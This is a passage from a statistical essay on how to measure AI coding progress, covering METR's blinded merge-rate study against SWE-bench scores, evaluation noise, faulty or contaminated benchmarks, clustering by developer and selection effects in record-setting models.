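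Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions their own project made years ago. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the human-written patches that the projects had originally merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. For the main analysis, it assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. A check of such patches for 27 tasks found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

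The adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The evidence for this gap is strong, but METR's evidence on whether the two measures rose at different speeds is much weaker. The table gives standard errors in brackets, and a positive number in the last column means that test scores rose faster than merge rates.

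| Data included | Gap between test score and merge rate (points) | Gap in yearly gains (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five, without the 68% adjustment | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Four record-setting models | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

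The estimates in the first column have the same sign in every row, and each gap is at least four times its standard error. In the second column, the main estimate is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. It more than halves when METR drops GPT-5, the only one of the five models that did not set a record on release. On scikit-learn it changes sign, meaning merge rates there rose faster than test scores. METR calls the trend result "only weak evidence". It may be weaker than that, because METR's standard errors treat the five models as fixed and leave out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on 47 patches and has a standard error of about 7 points.

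For record-setting models, the estimated difference between the two measures is 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The 95% interval runs from about −20 to +28, so it includes both zero and the main estimate of 9.6. As with price, an interval that includes zero doesn't show that the two measures rose at the same rate.

METR's analysis of time horizons is even less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. But the interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to +2 months, which METR describes as "so wide that it is hard to take seriously".

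METR's results imply that merge rates rose fairly quickly, though more slowly than test scores. The adjustment divides merge rates by 0.68 and leaves test scores unchanged, so it multiplies the yearly gain in merge rates by 1.47. This reduced the gap between the yearly gains in test scores and merge rates from 15.5 to 9.6 points. For the gap to shrink by 5.9 points, merge rates must have gained about 12.5 points a year before the adjustment and 18 after it. Test scores gained about 28 points a year, so METR's fitted line for adjusted merge rates rises about two thirds as fast as test scores.

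### The essay that saw no improvement

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* (LLM stands for large language model) suggests that the same five merge rates look more like a single step up towards the end of 2024, followed by a flat stretch, than like a rising line. The essay tests this impression with leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how well a curve predicts data it was not fitted to. The analyst removes one model, fits the curve to the other four, predicts the missing model's merge rate and squares the error. The curve's score is the average squared error after doing this for each of the five models, and a lower score is better.

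| Curve | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Rising line | 0.0129 |
| One step, then flat | 0.0117 |
| Constant throughout | 0.0100 |

The two curves that are flat in the second half of the period had smaller errors than the line. The essay concluded that merge rates had not risen in that half and that "llms have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year".

The four models in the latter half came out within seven months, between February and September 2025, so the claim about "over a year" holds only if nothing changed in the months after the data ended. The curve that scored best also has no step in it. If the ranking is good evidence for a flat trend after early 2025, it is equally good evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicts the essay's interpretation of the plot.

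The step function's score is also hard to interpret because only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before the step. Removing that model leaves no data for estimating the first level, and the essay does not explain how the author then predicted the model's score. The author also placed the step after looking at all five points, which gives this curve an advantage over the other two.

### Why a flat line can beat a true rise

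A line always fits a set of points at least as closely as a constant, because a constant is a line with a slope of zero. Leave-one-out cross-validation can still favour the constant, because it also penalises a curve for having more quantities to estimate.

Let t be the slope's t-ratio and s the residual scatter around the line. Adding a slope to the constant reduces the sum of squared residuals by t²s². In a large sample, each fitted parameter makes the sum of squared leave-one-out errors larger than the ordinary sum by about 2s², because the curve is fitted without the point it predicts. The line has one more parameter than the constant, so it has the smaller leave-one-out error only if t²s² is greater than 2s², that is, if the t-ratio is above √2, about 1.4.

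With few models the penalty is larger. If each of n models had the same influence on the line, the line would win only when

t² > (2n − 3) / (n − 2)

For five models the right-hand side is 7/3, so the t-ratio has to be above about 1.5.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more influence than METR's other four models because it came out in June 2024, eight months before any of them. Leaving it out means fitting the line to four models released within seven months of one another, then extending the line back eight months to predict the missing one. A small error in the slope becomes a large error in that prediction. This problem doesn't affect the constant, which predicts the average of the other four. If merge rates followed a straight line, this one prediction would account for about half of the line's total error on average.

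An error of 0.0100 for the constant implies that the five merge rates had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. This fits METR's unadjusted rates, whose trend is 12.5 points a year, but is too small for the adjusted ones. If the essay used the unadjusted rates and METR's release dates, the scatter around the line is about 7.4 points and the slope's standard error is about 7.4 points a year. That gives a t-ratio of 1.7, a p-value of about 0.19, and a 90% interval for the slope of about −5 to +30 points a year.

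The data that the essay took as evidence of no improvement gave an estimated rise of 12.5 points a year, about as many standard errors from zero as the MIT price estimate. A t-ratio of 1.7 would have been enough for the line to be preferred if the five models had been equally influential, but their release dates made some more influential than others.

A line could easily have a larger leave-one-out error than a constant even if merge rates were really rising. Suppose they rise by 12.5 points a year with the same scatter, and developers repeatedly release five new models on the same dates. The average leave-one-out error would be about 0.0130 for the line and 0.0117 for the constant. The constant would have the lower average error unless the true rise exceeded about 14 points a year. If the true trend were flat, the line's average error would be 1.9 times the constant's. In the essay it was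 only 1.3 times as large, though a single set of five models could produce either ratio by chance.

The constant, an average of five scores, may well be a safer guess than a badly estimated line for the score of a sixth model released in the same period. The essay treated this as evidence that the true slope is zero, which is a separate question. An equivalence test would have checked whether the data rule out a rise large enough to matter. They do not, because the upper bound is 30 points a year.

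The second half of the plot alone contains even less information. Assuming the same scatter, a line through the four models from February to September 2025 would have two degrees of freedom and a standard error of about 16 points a year, so its 90% interval would extend about 48 points a year on either side of the estimate. The data can't rule out that merge rates rose as fast as test scores over those seven months, or that they fell just as fast.

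Cross-validation is more useful with a longer series. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* used it to compare several trend shapes in data going back to 2023, and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures. But several accelerating curves did well on each measure, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

### Replies about the choice of models

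Readers of the essay objected that the five models were a poor basis for any trend. Three were from Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet series, one from its larger and more expensive Opus series, and one, GPT-5, from OpenAI. GPT-5 came late in the period and had a low merge rate, so it pulled the end of the trend line down. METR found that GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than the Anthropic models, which may reflect a difference between the two companies rather than a lack of change over time.

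METR's time horizons give this objection some support. Judged by merge decisions, the 50% horizon was 2 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a steady rise within one series. Opus 4 had a horizon of 4 minutes and GPT-5 only 2. These estimates are unstable because the benchmark has little variety in task length, and three models are an even smaller sample than five. Dropping GPT-5 because its result was low would also be choosing the data to suit the conclusion. A rule such as METR's, which kept only models that had set a record on test scores, is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on merge rates.

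A second objection is that merge decisions can hide improvement. Maintainers reject a patch with one remaining fault just as they reject a patch with ten, at least when the author can't respond to the review. METR's breakdown of rejections shows that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly changed, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, which a maintainer could fix much more easily. When METR instead counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the yearly gain was still about 10 points smaller than for test scores, so all-or-nothing grading does not explain the difference between the two trends.

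METR did not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Its agents had one attempt at each task, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after feedback. METR also thought that better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems.

The most common reply was that the data stopped too early. Many programmers had noticed a jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, released in November 2025 and February 2026, and METR had tested neither. The essay's postscript accepts that there may have been a jump, but adds that people had made similar claims throughout 2025 and that no one had measured merge rates as carefully for any model after Claude Sonnet 4.5.

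The essay was right on this last point. Programmers' impressions are a poor substitute for blinded reviews, and test scores had overstated how much of the models' work was ready to use. Its more cautious claim, that the plot contains no evidence that merge rates have improved since early 2025, is also defensible, since four models in seven months could hardly have provided any. But the essay was wrong to infer from this lack of evidence that merge rates had not improved.

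### Merge rates after Claude Sonnet 4.5

No one appears to have repeated METR's study with later models, so its series of blinded merge decisions ends in September 2025. Other researchers have tracked what happens to pull requests that AI agents submit to real projects. Their samples are far larger but are not a substitute for blinded merge decisions.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected 9,428 such pull requests from 489 Python projects, up to November 2025. Maintainers merged 77% of them, and the rate stayed fairly stable over time. This stability is weak evidence that progress had stopped. The researchers measured time by dividing each project's period of agent use into four equal quarters, so the last quarter might cover a week in one project and several months in another. They also grouped pull requests by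 coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, without separating the models each agent used. People may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which could keep the merge rate level while ability rises.

The differences between agents also make the overall rate hard to interpret. Maintainers merged 90% of the pull requests from Codex but 38% of those from Devin, an agent made by Cognition. Codex submitted nearly two thirds of the total. The overall merge rate could therefore rise or fall as people switch between agents, even if the models stay the same.

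A merge in a real project is also a loose measure of quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which examined 717 cases by hand, notes that some rejections may reflect a project's workflow more than the agent's code, and that some merges depend on human help. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches that agents had written to make software faster. Nine gave no significant gain on the main workload or made it slower.

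The closest later measure is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and the criteria a patch would have to meet for them to merge it. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on how many criteria it meets, weighted by importance. Automated tests check most of the behaviour, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. No maintainer reviews the individual patches, so the score is a prediction of what maintainers would decide.

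When Cognition released the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the 100 hardest tasks, at 34.3%. By September, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had reached 53.3% on the corresponding part of version 1.1, and in October Claude Opus 5.5 reached 54.6%. A gain of 20 points in under five months suggests that models were getting better at writing mergeable code, but the comparison is uncertain because the benchmark was revised in between. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, the new version gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online. That change would tend to lower scores, though other changes may have raised them.

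Scores and rankings also depend heavily on the standard used. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on the new version. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third of the six to last. METR's maintainers reviewed none of the models whose FrontierCode scores are given here, so these scores cannot extend METR's five points into a longer trend.

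## Would more tasks or repeated runs narrow the trend?

Giving the existing models more tasks, or running each agent several times and averaging, would make their scores more precise but would not visibly narrow the confidence bounds on the trend that the MIT researchers fitted to SWE-bench Verified scores. Errors in the scores probably account for only about 1% of the scatter around the trend line, and the rest comes from differences between models.

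### Two sources of error in a score

If an agent solves 60% of 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits this error into two parts whose variances add up to the total variance. One part comes from the choice of tasks, because another 500 tasks of the same kind might be slightly easier or harder. The other comes from run-to-run variation, because an agent that attempts the same task twice may solve it only once.

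A companion table to *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026) gives typical values on SWE-bench Verified for 150 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The total standard error was 2.2 points, and the choice of tasks alone would have produced 1.8. That leaves √(2.2² − 1.8²), or about 1.3 points, for run-to-run variation. Repeated runs reduce only the run-to-run variation, so even an unlimited number of them would lower the total error only to 1.8 points. More tasks reduce both parts, and four times as many would halve the total.

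### Why better scores would barely change the trend

The MIT trend is in logits, so the score error has to be too. Dividing the error by p(1−p) converts it to logits, giving 0.022 / 0.24 ≈ 0.09.

Gundlach and colleagues do not report how far models lay from their trend in scores, but we can estimate it from the standard error of the slope. For all 21 data points, that standard error was 0.50 logits a year. Multiplying it by √Sxx, where Sxx is again the spread of the dates, gives the residual scatter s. If the 21 dates were evenly spaced over 18 months, then

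Sxx = 1.5² × (21 × 22) / (12 × 20) = 4.33

s = 0.50 × √4.33 = 1.04 logits

With scatter of that size, models released when the fitted score was 50% would typically score from about 26% to 74%. The score error has a variance of 0.09², or 0.008, which is 0.8% of the total variance of 1.04², or 1.08. Measuring every score perfectly would reduce the standard error of the slope from 0.500 to 0.498.

The conclusion hardly depends on the assumption that the dates are evenly spaced. If they were bunched enough to make Sxx a quarter as large, the scatter would be about half a logit, and the score error would still make up only 3% of the variance. Even these shares are probably too high, because the models attempted the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every score, which moves the whole line up but has little effect on its slope.

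The same is true of the price trend. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a study of when coding agents should stop, found that the most expensive of four runs at a task typically cost 1.6 times as much as the cheapest. Variation of that size mostly averages out over hundreds of tasks, leaving an error of perhaps a percent or two in the cost of a full run, but under the same even-spacing assumption, a typical model's price differed from the fitted price by a factor of nearly five.

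Score error matters more for the frontier sample, because its five record-setting models lay much closer to their line. The same calculation gives a scatter of about 0.24 logits, and score error would account for about 15% of its variance. Score error in logits also grows near the top of the scale. At 97%, the highest score on the Vals AI leaderboard, the sampling error is 0.8 points, or 0.26 logits, almost three times the error in logits at 60%. More tasks would therefore help estimate a trend in logits through the newest models, especially tasks that those models sometimes fail.

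### Two intervals for the same line

Score error also matters more when there are few tasks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covered only 95 tasks and used a different kind of interval from the MIT study.

METR calculated its intervals with a bootstrap. This method draws patches at random from the original set, so that some appear several times and others not at all, then recalculates each model's merge rate and refits the line. Repeating this many times gives a range of slopes, which measures how much the result depends on the particular patches. As METR notes, the range leaves out uncertainty about how other models would have done, because every repetition uses the same five models. A regression interval, the kind in the MIT study, includes that uncertainty.

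The two methods can lead to different conclusions from the same data. METR's merge rates averaged about 21% before the adjustment for disagreement among maintainers. On 95 tasks, a 21% rate has a standard error of 4.2 points, which, given the release dates of METR's five models, becomes a standard error of about 4.2 points a year in the slope. The regression standard error was about 7.4, using the scatter estimated earlier from the Entropic Thoughts essay. Both rows below are approximations, since METR did not publish an interval for this slope.

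| Method | What varies | Rise in merge rate (points a year) | Standard error | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling patches | Patches from the same five models | 12.5 | 4.2 | 6 to 19 |
| Regression | Models and their patches | 12.5 | 7.4 | −5 to 30 |

The resampling interval, which allows for luck in the patches, suggests that the later models in this group probably wrote more mergeable patches than the earlier ones. The regression interval gives a range for how fast merge rates rise among the models that developers release, and five models are too few to establish that they rise at all. A claim about AI progress in general needs the regression interval. Using the narrower resampling interval for such a claim repeats the mistake of counting 2,500 verdicts on five models as 2,500 observations.

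The regression interval already includes score error, because measurement error scatters scores around the line, so it doesn't need to be added again. In METR's data, score error makes up about a third of the variance in the slope. If the maintainers had reviewed patches for all 500 tasks, which would have taken more than five times as much reviewing, the regression standard error would have fallen modestly, from 7.4 to about 6.4.

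### How many runs it takes to compare two agents

Many evaluations are run only to find out which of two agents is better. The scatter between models doesn't matter then, because the result isn't being generalized to other models, and the precision depends on the number of tasks and runs.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies across repeated runs with the same settings. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and ran each of the six agents at two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words). Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, making 60,000 attempts in total.

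A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B scored between 21.4% and 26.4% with one scaffold. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model choose the same words every time, did not remove the variation. Small numerical differences in how servers process requests can still change a word, which affects everything the model writes after it.

In one pair of runs on a Django task, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next step slightly differently. In one run it searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

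To find the number of runs needed to compare two agents, Bjarnason and colleagues use the formula

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the true difference between the agents. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With the experiment's median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Detecting 5 points takes only 2 runs of each.

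The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, so detecting a 1-point difference takes between 8 and 51 runs. The standard deviation should be smaller for agents that score near 100%, because they solve most tasks every time. At a score of 96% on 500 tasks, it cannot be more than about 0.9 points. Anthropic's 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 is an average of five trials, so its standard error from run-to-run variation is at most 0.4 points.

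A benchmark score averages over hundreds of tasks, which hides how much an agent's results vary on any one of them. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results varied more between identical runs of the typical pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. In comparisons using three runs of each pairing, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

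### Why some studies ask for thousands of tasks

Other studies from 2026 estimate how many tasks are needed, rather than how many runs, and get very different numbers. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested whether agents do better with a file of instructions about a project. The experiment used 17 tasks with three runs of each. In simulations, an experiment of that size missed a 30-point effect 43% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

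Going from three runs to ten raised the reported power to detect a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, which does not fully support Khatri's conclusion that extra runs barely help. But most of the tasks were ones that an agent either always solved or always failed, and repeating those adds almost nothing.

Yang and colleagues calculated that, with two runs per task, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents would take 1,184 tasks, and detecting a 1-point difference would take 4,735. SWE-bench Verified has 500. With eight runs per task, the required numbers of tasks fall to 296 and 1,184.

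These numbers are compatible with those of Bjarnason and colleagues. For a 2-point difference, 1,184 tasks with two runs each and 296 tasks with eight runs each both total 2,368 attempts per agent. The nine runs of 500 tasks from Bjarnason and colleagues total 4,500 attempts, but that figure would be 1,000 at the lowest standard deviation they observed and 6,500 at the highest, a range that includes 2,368.

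### Same tasks or new tasks

The precision of a comparison also depends on whether both agents attempt the same tasks. If they do, the evaluator can make a paired comparison by subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task and averaging the differences. A task that is hard for both agents then lowers both scores equally and does not affect the difference. If the agents attempt different tasks, one may score higher only because its tasks were easier.

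The training checkpoint values in Wang's companion table show how large this effect can be. The last column below is 1.96 times the standard error, the smallest observed difference that would be significant at the 5% level. The second and fourth rows come from values in that table, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Design with 500 tasks per agent | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
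|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, one run each | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Same tasks, one run each | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Same tasks, average of ten runs | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Same tasks, unlimited runs | 0.22 | 0.4 |

Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes nearly all of the error from the choice of tasks, and repeated runs then remove most of the remaining error. Repeated runs are therefore much more useful for comparing two agents than for measuring one agent's score, where they would reduce the error only from 2.2 to 1.8 points.

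Checkpoints are an unusually favourable case because closely related models tend to fail on the same tasks. The 0.22 in the last row would be larger for two unrelated agents with different strengths. Suppose the difference between their chances of success varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The choice of 500 tasks would then leave a standard error of 1.3 points in the comparison, however many times the agents ran, and a study with 80% power could detect only differences of about 3.8 points or more.

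This remaining error matters when judging which agent is better at bug fixing in general, because scores depend on which tasks the benchmark happens to include. Bjarnason and colleagues measured variation on one fixed set of tasks, so their 9 or 36 runs are enough to establish only which agent is better at those 500 tasks. With the invented 30-point variation, detecting a 1-point difference in general ability would take about 7,000 tasks, even with unlimited runs. The true number could be higher, because tasks from the same project resemble one another and nearly half of the benchmark comes from Django.

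The most precise comparison uses the same runs as well as the same tasks. Yang and colleagues tested rules for ending a run early, such as stopping once the agent's own tests have passed twice on the same patch. They could apply such a rule to a recorded run and compare the patch at that point with the final one. The two patches were usually identical, so detecting a 2-point change took only 56 tasks instead of 1,184. This method cannot compare two models, since they never share a run.

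Developers' published scores do not always allow even an ordinary paired comparison, because they can cover different sets of tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and that developers commonly omit tasks that do not run reliably. A score of 75% on 477 tasks would be 71.6% on all 500 if the agent failed the 23 omitted tasks.

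### Errors that no interval includes

All these calculations assume that a task counts as solved when the agent has repaired the bug by its own ability. Faulty tests and contamination (a model having seen the tasks or their solutions in training) both break this assumption. A confidence interval does not capture either problem, because it measures only how much results vary, and an error that affects every run in the same way does not add to that variation.

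OpenAI dropped the benchmark for these reasons in February 2026, after auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the task description never mentioned. In one pylint task, the tests import a function named get_annotation, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

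The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI left 362 tasks unaudited. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed. Later, in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models look for tests that would reject a reasonable repair, and both models flagged 23% of the tasks. The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the flagged tests, 61% of the patches that had failed them passed. Counting those patches as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission's score, or 7 to 12 percentage points.

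Tests can also be too weak. Aggarwal and Hu cite an earlier study, SWE-ABS, in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these tasks requires a parameter that the description does not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from Django's release notes.

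Later scores fit this explanation. At 97.0%, Claude Opus 5 failed about 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. It may have seen the solutions or be good at guessing what the tests require. Aggarwal and Hu found a few tasks that nearly all top agents passed even though the tests depended on an arbitrary choice.

An error that is the same for every model raises or lowers a trend line without changing its slope. But contamination probably grows over time, because newer models train on more text about the benchmark. Suppose it added nothing to scores at the start of the MIT study's 18 months but raised a score of 60% to 65% by the end. The trend would then be too steep by about 0.14 logits a year. Contamination would also distort the price trend, because newer models would appear to score higher for the same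 money. In the MIT data, a score one logit higher cost about seven times as much, so this amount of contamination would look like a 1.3-fold fall in price each year even if prices had not changed.

Tests that reject correct repairs usually make the trend too shallow, because they limit how far scores can rise. If no agent could pass the 82 flawed tasks, an improvement from 60% to 90% on the rest would appear as a rise from 50% to 75%. In logits, the measured gain would be 1.1 instead of 1.8. But if newer models learn from contamination how to pass the faulty tests, their scores on those tasks rise quickly and the trend becomes too steep. More runs, more tasks of the same kind or more models with the same problem would narrow the interval without correcting the slope.

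Changing to another benchmark does not necessarily help. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after a similar audit found that about 30% of those tasks were broken. The best score had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If agents could not pass broken tasks, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so the best-scoring agent must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. Some of these are easier to pass because their tests check too little.

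## How does the choice of models affect the trend and its interval?

The models used to estimate a trend are rarely independent of one another or representative of what developers released. Dependence between models usually makes the calculated interval too narrow. An unrepresentative sample can shift the trend and even produce apparent progress where there was none. The MIT price trend on SWE-bench Verified has both problems.

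### Why 21 data points hold less information than 21 models

The MIT study's equation assumes that the errors in the data points are independent of each other. Two of the 21 points are repeat entries for models whose price had changed. Gundlach and colleagues also counted Claude 3.7 as separate models at different reasoning settings, which control how long it works on a problem before answering. Models from one developer also share training methods and pricing policies, so if one is unusually expensive for its score, the next may be too.

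A repeat entry is a particular problem for the trend in scores because it adds an old score at a later date, which makes progress look slower even though no model has changed.

Survey statisticians measure the cost of such dependence with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, applies to AI evaluation. If observations come in groups of m, and the errors of two members of a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

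design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent observations that would provide the same information. Suppose that 19 models come from families of four on average and that ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 19 models provide about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the standard error is 38% larger than it would be for 19 independent models. The effective sample size is smaller still when families are uneven. If five developers had released 8, 6, 3, 1 and 1 of the 19 models, it would be about 8.

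These numbers apply to an average score. Dependence matters less for a trend slope if each family's models have different dates. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) gives the approximate factor as 1 + (m − 1)ρρₜ, where ρₜ is the correlation between the dates of models in the same family. If every developer released models throughout the period, ρₜ would be close to zero and the slope would lose almost no precision, because a developer whose models always score high raises both ends of the line equally. With ρₜ at 0.3, the 19 models would give about as much precision as 15 independent ones.

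Counting different reasoning settings of one model as separate entries is the worst case, because they share a release date as well as a model. If the errors of three settings had a correlation of 0.8, the three entries together would provide about as much information as 1.15 independent models.

The formula assumes that a developer's models all lie above or below the line by a similar amount. If some developers improve faster than others, the slope depends on which developers are in the sample, even when their releases cover the whole period. For example, if developers' trends differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits a year, the average trend of five developers has a standard error of at least 0.5/√5, or 0.22 logits a year, even if each has released a hundred models.

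### Clustered standard errors with few developers

Economists usually deal with dependence by calculating a clustered standard error, which estimates its effect from the data instead of assuming a value for ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this method for benchmarks that ask several questions about the same passage of text. An analyst could also use it for a trend, with models grouped by developer:

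SE² = Σ_developers ( Σ_models (tᵢ − t̄)eᵢ )² / Sxx²

Here eᵢ is a model's distance from the fitted line, and the inner sum covers one developer's models. If a developer's late models all lie above the line, their terms add up before squaring and raise the standard error, while errors in opposite directions cancel.

The method allows errors within a group to be related in any way, but it assumes that different groups are independent. This assumption may fail if developers copy one another's techniques or train on the same public code. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that the results can also be unreliable in small samples. In the extreme case where an analyst put every model in a single group, the standard error would be exactly zero, because least squares chooses the line so that the products (tᵢ − t̄)eᵢ add up to zero over the whole sample.

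The clustered standard error is usually too small when there are only a few groups. Cameron and Miller report simulations with no real effect, so a test at the 5% level should falsely find an effect in 5% of them. The last column uses a correction designed for small numbers of groups.

| Number of groups | False positives, standard method | False positives, corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.8% | 6.2% |
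| 20 | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 20.8% | 13.8% |

Unequal group sizes made the problem worse. With ten groups, the false positive rate rose to 18.3% when half had 10 observations and half had 50.

Most models in the MIT sample are proprietary and come from only a few companies. Clustering by developer would therefore leave few clusters, placing the analysis near the bottom of the table. If the interval shrank after clustering, an analyst would have no reason to trust the narrower one.

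MacKinnon and colleagues recommend also using the wild cluster bootstrap in most analyses. The analyst fits the data with a slope of zero, then randomly chooses, for each developer, whether to reverse the signs of all its errors or leave them unchanged, and refits the trend. Repeating this shows how large a t-ratio can arise when there is no trend. But with five developers there are only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of reversals, and each has a mirror image that gives a t-ratio of the same size. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however clear the trend.

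A simpler check is to leave out one developer at a time and see how far the estimate moves. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb build this idea into the standard error and the bootstrap in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023). They find that it can make both much more reliable when groups are few or uneven. METR in effect left out one developer when it dropped GPT-5, the only OpenAI model in its study of merge decisions, and the estimated difference between the two trends more than halved.

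Bayesian models can also help, because they add an assumption about how much groups differ. In simulations of small evaluations with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such a model gave better intervals than clustered standard errors. But with only five developers, the interval's width would depend heavily on that assumption.

### Record scores rise even without progress

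The MIT study's frontier trend of 1.00 logit a year can't be used to test whether models improved. It is based on five record-setting models, so its slope would be positive even if newer models were no better on average.

Suppose 19 models of varying quality arrive in random order. The first is automatically a record. The second has a one-in-two chance of beating it, the third has a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of records is

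1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/19 = 3.5

with a standard deviation of 1.4. The MIT data have five, which is about one standard deviation more than expected. A random order would produce five or more records 23% of the time.

The record could also rise quickly without any progress. If the trend were flat with bell-shaped scatter, the first of 19 models would on average lie on the line, and the best would lie about 1.84 standard deviations above it. If the models' dates were evenly spaced, the estimated scatter for all models would be 1.04 logits, and chance alone would raise the record by about 1.9 logits over the 18 months. The frontier slope corresponds to a rise of at most about 1.5 logits. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of chance, because the first model in the data may have been one of the best available at the time rather than a random draw. Even so, a frontier slope of 1.00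 is not by itself evidence that the typical model improved.

The frontier trend is useful to someone who always uses the best available agent and wants to know how fast the top score is rising, whatever the reason. Records also become stronger evidence as the series gets longer, because they soon become rare in a random order. Putting 85 models, the number on the Vals AI leaderboard, in random order would produce only about five records.

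The five records may also come mostly from one company. METR chose mainly Anthropic models for its study because they had held the SWE-bench Verified record for most of the benchmark's history. A trend through the record-setting models may therefore be close to Anthropic's trend. A sample of one developer contains almost no information about how much developers differ.

### How the Pareto filter can create a price decline

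The filter behind the study's main price estimate has a similar effect. It compares each model only with earlier ones, so a new model has to offer something that no earlier model did, and this gets harder as the number of earlier models grows. Expensive models can enter the sample early, but later models tend to stay in it only if they are cheap for their score or score unusually high.

The table gives an invented example with six models that all score 60%.

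| Month of release | Cost of a run | Kept by the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | Yes |
| 3 | $800 | No |
| 6 | $100 | Yes |
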